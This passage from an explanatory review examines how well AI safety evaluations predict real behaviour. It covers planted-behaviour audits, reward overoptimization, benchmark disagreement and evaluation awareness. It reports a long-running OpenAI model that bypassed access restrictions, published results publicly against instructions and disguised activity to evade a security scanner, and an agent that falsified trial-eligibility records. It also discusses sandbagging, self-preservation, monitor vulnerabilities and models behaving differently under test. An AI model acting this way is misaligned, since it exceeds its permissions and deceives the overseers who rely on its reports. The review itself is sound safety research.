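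The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations of the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent of the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tested the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended several that are nearly useless on the hardest.

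All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to look for one. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity but not specificity, and it allows the agent a generous ten guesses. One result suggests that false alarms would be a problem. A tool meant to make models answer more honestly often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Each tool's score comes from 896 investigations, but these cover only 14 behaviours in one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues had already used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools.

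### Measuring a known quirk

Finding an unknown behaviour is harder than measuring a known one. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool for measuring known behaviours. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool writes scenarios that might provoke it, plays them out with the model and grades each conversation for that behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

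Researchers validated Bloom by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 ten quirks, using written instructions hidden from Bloom's grader rather than training. They then compared 50 conversations with each quirky version to 50 with the ordinary model. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but Bloom had not missed anything, because ordinary Claude turned out to promote itself about as often as the version instructed to do so. Every test of this kind carries this risk, since researchers know which behaviour they planted but not every behaviour the model already had.

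The test was fairly easy because Bloom was looking for a known quirk, and a model with explicit instructions probably shows its quirk often and strongly. Separating such a model from an ordinary one doesn't show that Bloom's rates are accurate. The rates also depend on which language model plays the user. For a quirk that makes a model increasingly cheerful during a conversation, the average gap between the quirky and ordinary versions was about 6 points when most models played the user, but only 1 point when GPT-5 did.

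Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom's grader with human judgement, because a shared grader's mistakes can go unnoticed, as in deployment simulation. On 40 hand-graded conversations, the rank correlation with the human grades was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for the next best grader. They had refined the grading instructions using mistakes by these two models, which probably gave both an advantage. The 40 conversations cover 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each.

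### Comparing models without labelled answers

Sometimes nobody has labelled any answers as safe or unsafe. A Norwegian public agency, for instance, may have to choose between language models although no safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose a way to check a scoring tool in this situation. In their own tool, SimpleAudit, one language model (the auditor) plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model (the judge) grades how serious any failure is. The result is a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They require the tool to pass three checks:

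1. *Responsiveness.* The score must separate models that are known to differ in safety. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with modified copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. For a randomly chosen run of each, the ordinary model had the higher score 89 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model's size and on which auditor and judge they used.
2. *Target sensitivity.* The score must depend mainly on the model under test. On a measure of explained variance that runs from 0 to 1, the model under test accounted for 0.52, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 1.)
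3. *Reproducibility.* Repeated runs must agree. For safe models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten, and the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away.

The first check is a small planted-behaviour test, with only three pairs of models, all from the Qwen3.5 family, and ten runs of each version. The two versions in each pair differ mainly in whether they refuse, so a tool that only counted refusals would pass. The third check's figure of 0.9 is too favourable because the nine runs are part of the ten-run average. If single runs scatter by 8.3 points, the average of ten is typically almost 3 points away from the average that endless runs would give.

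Gautam and colleagues claim only that scores from a tool that passes support statements such as "model A did better than model B on these scenarios", and only when the scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge, settings and number of runs are fixed. The scores do not certify a model as safe or cover every hazard, and experts in the field still have to judge whether they reflect safety in real use. The choice of auditor is particularly important because a very strong auditor drives even the safe models to low scores, which erases the differences between them.

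The Norwegian example shows why a single score is not enough. The Borealis model outscored Google's Gemma 3 at all four sizes compared, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. But in the scenarios about language, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The best Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100.

They applied the same checks to Petri, which grades conversations on 38 dimensions. Some dimensions passed and others failed, so the checks do reject some measures. They have not yet tried the checks on deliberately bad scoring tools, which they suggest as a next step.

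### Is planted behaviour too easy to find?

Deliberately training a behaviour into a model may leave traces that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 models trained on narrow topics. They compared each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web pages before and after this training. The differences revealed the topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, they corresponded to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

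A tool that inspects a model's internals could therefore pass a planted-behaviour test by detecting the narrow training, but fail on a model whose bad behaviour arose another way. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Minder and colleagues can't rule out that other traces remain.

AuditBench provides some evidence that planted behaviours are not always easy to find. Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse there than the best tools that only exchange text with it, which would be surprising if the traces left by planting made the behaviours obvious. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that the AuditBench models may be easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that directly trained behaviour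 is harder to detect than behaviour that arises by accident.

Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a sensitivity measured on planted behaviour can't simply be adjusted to estimate the sensitivity to natural behaviour. A failure is easier to interpret than a success. If an audit misses a saboteur that makes no attempt to hide, there is little reason to trust it to catch anything subtler, but if it finds that saboteur, the result shows only that it can catch obvious cases.

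Behaviour that nobody planted would be a better test. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also helped find unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into "spiritual bliss". This shows that it can detect unplanted behaviours, but Bricken and colleagues can't tell how many it missed. Developers could instead test an evaluation on an old model whose faults they discovered later, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. That test would still cover only the faults that somebody eventually noticed.

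### A planted preference

In all of these tests, the evaluation only observes the model, but a proxy can also become less accurate when a developer trains a model to score well on it. For example, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Eventually the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

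Measuring how people would rate a language model's answers throughout optimisation against a proxy would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose preferences counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and measured the gold score during optimisation.

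They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

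where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Each score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, reached by keeping the best of about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the gold score is a third lower than at its peak, even though the chosen answer has the highest proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The curve fitted well, and they describe this as a true advance prediction. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made it possible to predict the highest gold score a proxy of a given size would reach.

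The main doubt is whether a reward model can stand in for people. The gold and proxy models have the same architecture and may share mistakes that people don't make. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning curve on newer methods, which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4's choices between answers served as the ground truth. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

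The choice between the two shapes matters for extrapolation. If both curves peak at d = 2 with a score of 1, then at d = 4 the reinforcement learning curve is still at about 0.6, while the quadratic is at zero.

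## Whether safety scores can be validated for more capable models

Suppose a safety score has correctly predicted how often twenty released language models misbehave in use, including several that nobody used to fit the relation. A developer who now applies the score to a more capable model makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | Tests that can check it | Tests that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the score because it happened to fit the past models | Scoring models released after its publication | Leaving out a model that the researchers had already seen |
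| Someone accurately measured the misbehaviour in those models | Human review of a random sample of real use; planting misbehaviour to see how much the grader misses | Agreement with another benchmark, or with the same grader |
| The score relates to misbehaviour in the same way in the new model | Withholding whole families and training methods | Withholding random models whose siblings remain |
| The new model lies within the range of the old ones, or the relation continues beyond it | Predicting the strongest existing models from weaker ones | Any test on models of similar strength |
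| The new model does not behave differently because someone is testing it | Comparing test results with real use; planting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test | More tests that the model can recognise |

Researchers can in principle settle whether the score was chosen for its fit and whether anyone measured the misbehaviour, because both questions are about past models. The other assumptions are about the new model. Tests on older models can show that such an assumption has failed before, but if it held in those tests, that is only indirect evidence that it holds for the new model.

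The evidence so far on new families and stronger models mostly concerns capability, whereas a safety score usually measures propensity.

### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A developer choosing a language model to work as an agent might compare the candidates on one safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a comparison depends on the benchmark. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and three had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if the recorded actions of other agents were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

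The benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of all. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But even if one score reliably predicts one kind of misbehaviour, a developer can't assume that another score does too.

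Wang and colleagues also show how easily a relation can appear by chance in a small group of models. Among the first seven models, those that recognised harmless records well on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 models the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

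The AgentHarm result for Llama 3.1 8B may be due to how the safety score is calculated. The score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, whether it refused or merely failed. Suppose a weak model refuses half of the tasks and completes 20 per cent of the work in the rest. It scores 0.90. A stronger model that refuses just as often but completes 90 per cent of the work in the rest scores 0.55. The score drops only because the second model is more capable. A relation fitted to weak models would therefore mix propensity to refuse with capability, and the score alone wouldn't show which had changed.

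A headline score can even reward a model that makes no judgement at all. R-Judge reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the score is 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

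The strongest relation in the audit was between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Resampling the developers gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result fits the pattern in climate science that a proxy is more reliable when it closely resembles its target.

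### Misbehaviour in successive versions

*ODCV-Bench* provides some evidence on whether a new version of a model will behave about as well as the last one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* and later extended it to 2026 models. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works in a simulated computer environment and has a numerical target that conflicts with its rules. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that these values were data entry errors and overwrote all 25 records.

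Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only says reaching it is desirable, for a total of 80 runs per model. Four language models graded each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. A model's grades of its own runs did not count. The 12 current models had violation rates between 0 and 62.8 per cent.

Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on the predecessors of nine of these models:

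| Product family | Older version | Newer version | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
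| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| Minimax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the sampling error. For most families, 40 scenarios are too few to show the direction of change.

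The same figures can test the persistence baseline. Using each older version's violation rate as the forecast for its successor gives an average error of 8.4 points. Using the average rate of the nine older versions as the forecast for every family gives an average error of 12.6 points, so persistence has a skill of about 0.34. Nearly all of this skill comes from Claude Opus, which had almost no violations in either version. Without Claude Opus, the skill is about 0.05. Part of the remaining error is sampling noise, but the two largest errors were both underestimates of the new version's violation rate.

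This comparison uses the same benchmark for both versions, so it tests whether a propensity persists from one to the next. It doesn't test whether the benchmark predicts violations in real use. Li and colleagues say it can't estimate the rate of real incidents, and no human checked the graders' scores.

A small change of setting can also affect behaviour more than a change of model version. In two scenarios the agent had nearly the same job, checking experimental data against statistical thresholds and reporting the outcome. The models committed violations in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal. The violation rate in either scenario would have been a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

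### A general factor with two exceptions

If propensities tend to occur together, a developer could measure a few and infer the rest. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and resistance to correction. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Its grades correlated at 0.84 with human grades on a sample of 50 scenarios.

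Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A principal component analysis found one general factor that explained 60.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 7.8 per cent for the next component. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's score on this factor might predict behaviours nobody has tested. They haven't yet checked this by leaving out some behaviours or developers and predicting them from the rest.

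The general factor explains little of the variation in some behaviours that matter a great deal in a more capable model. It explains 93 per cent of the variance in strategic deception, but only about 5 per cent in sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and about 1 per cent in self-preservation. These shares are the squares of each behaviour's correlation with the factor, which was 0.963, 0.232 and −0.113 respectively. Nearly all the models had almost perfect scores on sandbagging, which left little variation to explain. Across 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is indistinguishable from zero, so it does not support Petrova and Burden's suggestion that self-preservation may conflict with general alignment. The safer conclusion is that good behaviour in other areas is no evidence about self-preservation.

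The factor may also be unstable, as they acknowledge, because it was estimated from 24 models and 37 behaviours. The models are not independent either. Developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once, which could produce a general factor without any deeper connection between them. If so, the factor would hold only as long as developers kept training their models that way.

The general score had a correlation of 0.72 with capability across 19 of the models. More capable models will not necessarily behave better, however, because other behaviours show the opposite trend. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a rank correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). ODCV-Bench gave mixed results. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had a higher violation rate than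 the 20-billion one (36.2 against 28.8 per cent), while the larger of two Qwen 3.6 models had a lower rate than the smaller. Li and colleagues found that the larger gpt-oss model sometimes investigated its tools more thoroughly and then exploited what it found. Greater capability can therefore create new ways to misbehave that do not appear in the smaller model's record.

### Behaviour in settings that the tests left out

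*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes this problem in a model the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it got around restrictions on outside access and published its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only internally. In another, it disguised part of its activity to get past a security scanner that had blocked it.

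According to OpenAI, the earlier evaluations were designed for models that worked over shorter periods, and they missed several problems. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this model kept trying. The company's controls mostly judged single actions, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together had an unacceptable result. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs.

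The longer a task, the more likely a model is to try to get around a restriction at least once. If it does so in 1 of every 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one attempt is about 2 per cent in a test of 20 steps and about 86 per cent in a run of 2,000. These figures assume that the rate per step stays the same. If the rate rises because the model becomes more inventive after repeated failures, or forgets its instructions, even a precise estimate from short tests will be too low.

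OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But these situations had prompted the changes, so they were not a held-out set. OpenAI also reports that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. That would be evidence that the evaluations predict such behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures.

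Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because they don't see what the models do inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A developer that uses a monitor with such gaps to count misbehaviour will undercount it, as it would with an unreliable grader.

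### When awareness of testing changes

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If the size of this difference varies from one model to the next, it could make a fitted relation between test results and behaviour in use unreliable. A constant difference would matter little. For example, if every model misbehaved half as often in testing as in use, a developer could double the rate measured in testing.

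Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m in use and recognises a fraction a of its tests. In the tests it recognises, it misbehaves only c times as often as usual. Then

$$\text{rate in testing} = m\,[1 - a(1-c)]$$

Suppose the older models misbehave in 10 per cent of cases, but recognise 10 per cent of their tests and never misbehave in those. They therefore misbehave in 9 per cent of tests, and the developer learns to multiply test results by 1.11. The next model also misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases but recognises 60 per cent of its tests. It misbehaves in only 4 per cent of tests, so the forecast is 4.4 per cent. The developer would conclude that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although it had not changed.

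Evaluation awareness seems to vary between model generations. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses mentioned that it might be in a test in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Training can change this awareness even when the model's size stays the same. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used the OLMo models because intermediate versions from every stage of training are public. They gave each version the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and counted how often its written reasoning mentioned a possible test.

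After pretraining, the share was about 1 per cent. It rose substantially when the developers trained the model to imitate example answers, many of which themselves mentioned testing, and fell sharply when they trained it to prefer some answers over others. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it rose by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on one benchmark. A relation fitted after one training stage could therefore fail after the next. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that leading commercial models may be trained very differently, and they measured only awareness that the model put into words.

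Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models from four families. They measured awareness with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They left out the Qwen models because the results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

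Manek (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 and two other model families in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The table gives the probe's accuracy as the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of one test prompt and one real prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parameters | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.711 | – |
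| 1.5–2 billion | 0.791 | 0.756 |
| 3 billion | 0.792 | – |
| 7–9 billion | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| 14 billion | 0.754 | – |
| 27–32 billion | 0.730 | 0.586 |

Accuracy rose and fell in Qwen 2.5 and only fell in Gemma 2. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the prompts and found no sign that they had. Manek's model families and methods differ from those of Chaudhary and colleagues, so the power law Chaudhary and colleagues found may still describe the models they chose. But it evidently doesn't hold for every family, and leaving out the one that didn't fit made it look more general than it was.

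Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reached a similar conclusion with 37 open models. The best model distinguished test conversations from real ones with an accuracy of 0.714 on the same scale, compared with 0.819 for people. Training to follow instructions raised accuracy by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.07. The best accuracy fell to 0.622 when the format of the prompts gave no clue to their purpose, so much of the apparent awareness came from recognising the format.

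It is less clear how much awareness affects behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests in different wordings. The models complied 18.0 per cent of the time with the original wording, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. A sentence about the circumstances can therefore reduce compliance by about a third. But because compliance was lowest when the models were told that the situation was real, the averages don't support the paper's claim that tests make models look safer than they are.

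Other experiments found a clearer effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed overall. It also cites an experiment in which training on documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned a test.

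That last result matters because developers mostly estimate awareness from what a model writes. In the example above, suppose the new model mentions testing in only half of the tests it recognises. A developer who corrects only for the 30 per cent of tests in which the model mentions testing would estimate a misbehaviour rate of 0.04/0.7, or 5.7 per cent, instead of the true 10 per cent. Withholding families can't reveal this error if the target is another test that the models recognise. A comparison with real use can reveal it, and so can deployment simulation if the model mistakes the simulation for real use, as GPT-5.2 seemed to.

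### Withholding families to test a safety score

None of these propensity studies fits a predictor to some developers' models and tests it on another developer's. The closest is the audit by Wang and colleagues, who removed one developer at a time and recalculated their correlations. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 with all developers included, but ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one was removed. A single developer can therefore determine the apparent relation, but Wang and colleagues did not predict the removed developer's results.

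A full test of a safety score might work as follows:

1. Choose one kind of misbehaviour in real use, such as an agent breaking an explicit restriction during coding work, and define it identically for every developer.
2. Fix the score, the formula and the grading instructions before anyone sees the rates in use.
3. Withhold one family at a time, as in the tests of capability, and predict each withheld model's rate in use. Models that share a base model, a developer or a known teacher count as one family.
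4. Compare the errors with two baselines, the average rate in the other families and a prediction from capability alone.
5. Have people check a random sample of sessions, including ones that the automatic grader did not flag.
6. Repeat the test with only older models in the calibration set and only the newest models of the withheld family as targets.

The capability baseline matters because a general alignment score can have a correlation of 0.72 with capability. A safety score adds nothing if it predicts misbehaviour no better than a mathematics benchmark does. A developer forecasting its own next model should also use a persistence baseline, which assumes that the next model will behave like the previous one. This baseline is unavailable when the whole model family is withheld.

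Measuring how often the behaviour occurs in real use would be the hardest part. If an agent breaks a restriction in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a developer has to examine about a million sessions to find 100 cases, and the estimated rate would still be uncertain by about 20 per cent either way. Only developers have that many sessions. An independent evaluator working inside several companies could apply the same definition of a violation at each one without publishing users' conversations. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments of this kind for other reasons, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

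Even then, there might be only eight or ten independent families, so the test would be much better at detecting a bad score than at confirming a good one.

### What AI has that climate science lacks, and the reverse

AI researchers can check their forecasts much sooner than climate scientists can. A climate scientist who projects European temperatures for 2041–2060 has to wait decades for a single result. OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 within weeks, and each new release provides another case. AI researchers can also run the same system thousands of times, change one sentence in its instructions, or plant a behaviour in it, while climate scientists cannot run comparable experiments on the Earth.

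When outcomes are frequent, a track record can be built, but slowly. A developer that releases a major model every three months would need more than seven years to collect the 29 successes in a row that would establish 90 per cent coverage. Pooling results from several developers would be faster, but their models share data and errors. The calculation also assumes that the relation stays the same over those years, while training methods have been changing much faster.

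Climate scientists have the advantage that using a proxy such as spring snowmelt to predict warming doesn't change the climate. They may adjust their climate models to match an observation, but a language model's developer adjusts the system whose behaviour the proxy is supposed to predict.

Suppose misbehaviour in use has always been about twice as common as in a test. The current model misbehaves in 4 per cent of test cases and 8 per cent of real ones. The developer trains its successor on scenarios similar to the test, and the rate in testing falls to 1 per cent. If the training also improved behaviour elsewhere, the rate in use might fall to 2 per cent, as the old relation predicts. If the model learned to behave well only in test-like scenarios, the rate in use would still be 8 per cent. Data from the older models can't show which of these happened. Gao and colleagues found a more extreme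 effect in experiments with reward models, where optimising a proxy for long enough made the true score fall.

The adjustment can also provide evidence, just as correcting the simulated snow in a climate model can. A developer who trains away a fault in one set of scenarios can check whether it also disappears in another set that had no influence on the training. OpenAI makes this type of claim when it reports that its incident-based evaluations led to safer use.

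Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, calculate how large that second set has to be. They treat the intended behaviour as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own test and pass mark. A model trained on some of the requirements has a penalty between 0 and 1 for each one it misses. To estimate the difference between the average penalty on the training requirements and on the whole population to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, their simplest method uses

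$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

new requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, N is 3,506, with ten examples of each. This number is sufficient but may be more than necessary. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios.

The guarantee covers only requirements drawn from the population that the researchers wrote down, so it would not have covered OpenAI's long-running agent unless they had already thought to include long-running work. It also applies only to a model fixed before the evaluation. Once a developer uses the results to improve the model, the new version needs new requirements, and so does each more capable model after it.
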